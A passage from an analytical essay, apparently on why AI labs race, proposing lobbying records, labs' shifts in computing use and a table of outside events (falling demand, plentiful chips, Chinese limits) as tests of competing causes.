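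Lobbying records could help show whether labs race out of fear or hope. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, responded to the September warnings by pointing out that technology companies have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. A lab that truly wants a joint slowdown should lobby for binding limits and offer to be the first to let inspectors in.

A firm's behavior after it changes its view of the prize would also be evidence, provided little else changed at the same time. Meta's turn toward superintelligence in 2025 is a poor test because the company was also recovering from a disappointing model. Anthropic may be a better one because it told investors in November that it might soon reach its threshold for AI-driven research. If it then moves computing power from customers to research and keeps its best models to itself for longer, the most natural explanation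 would be belief in a self-reinforcing lead.

Outside events could test the causes too, by weakening one of them at a time.

| Event | Cause it would weaken | What labs should do if that cause matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Customers spend less on AI | Present revenue | Launch fewer products and cut research that won't soon pay |
| The main labs finish selling shares | Investors | Stop timing launches to fundraising |
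| Chips become plentiful | Competition for inputs | Sign shorter contracts and build less in advance |
| China accepts limits that others can inspect | National rivalry | Support the same limits at home |
| A lab automates its research and rivals keep up | Belief in a decisive prize | Guard research less closely and spend less to be first |

Some of these events would weaken several causes at once. A fall in demand, for example, would also frighten investors and leave chips idle. The last event would test the belief most directly, but no one could observe the result until a lab had automated its research.
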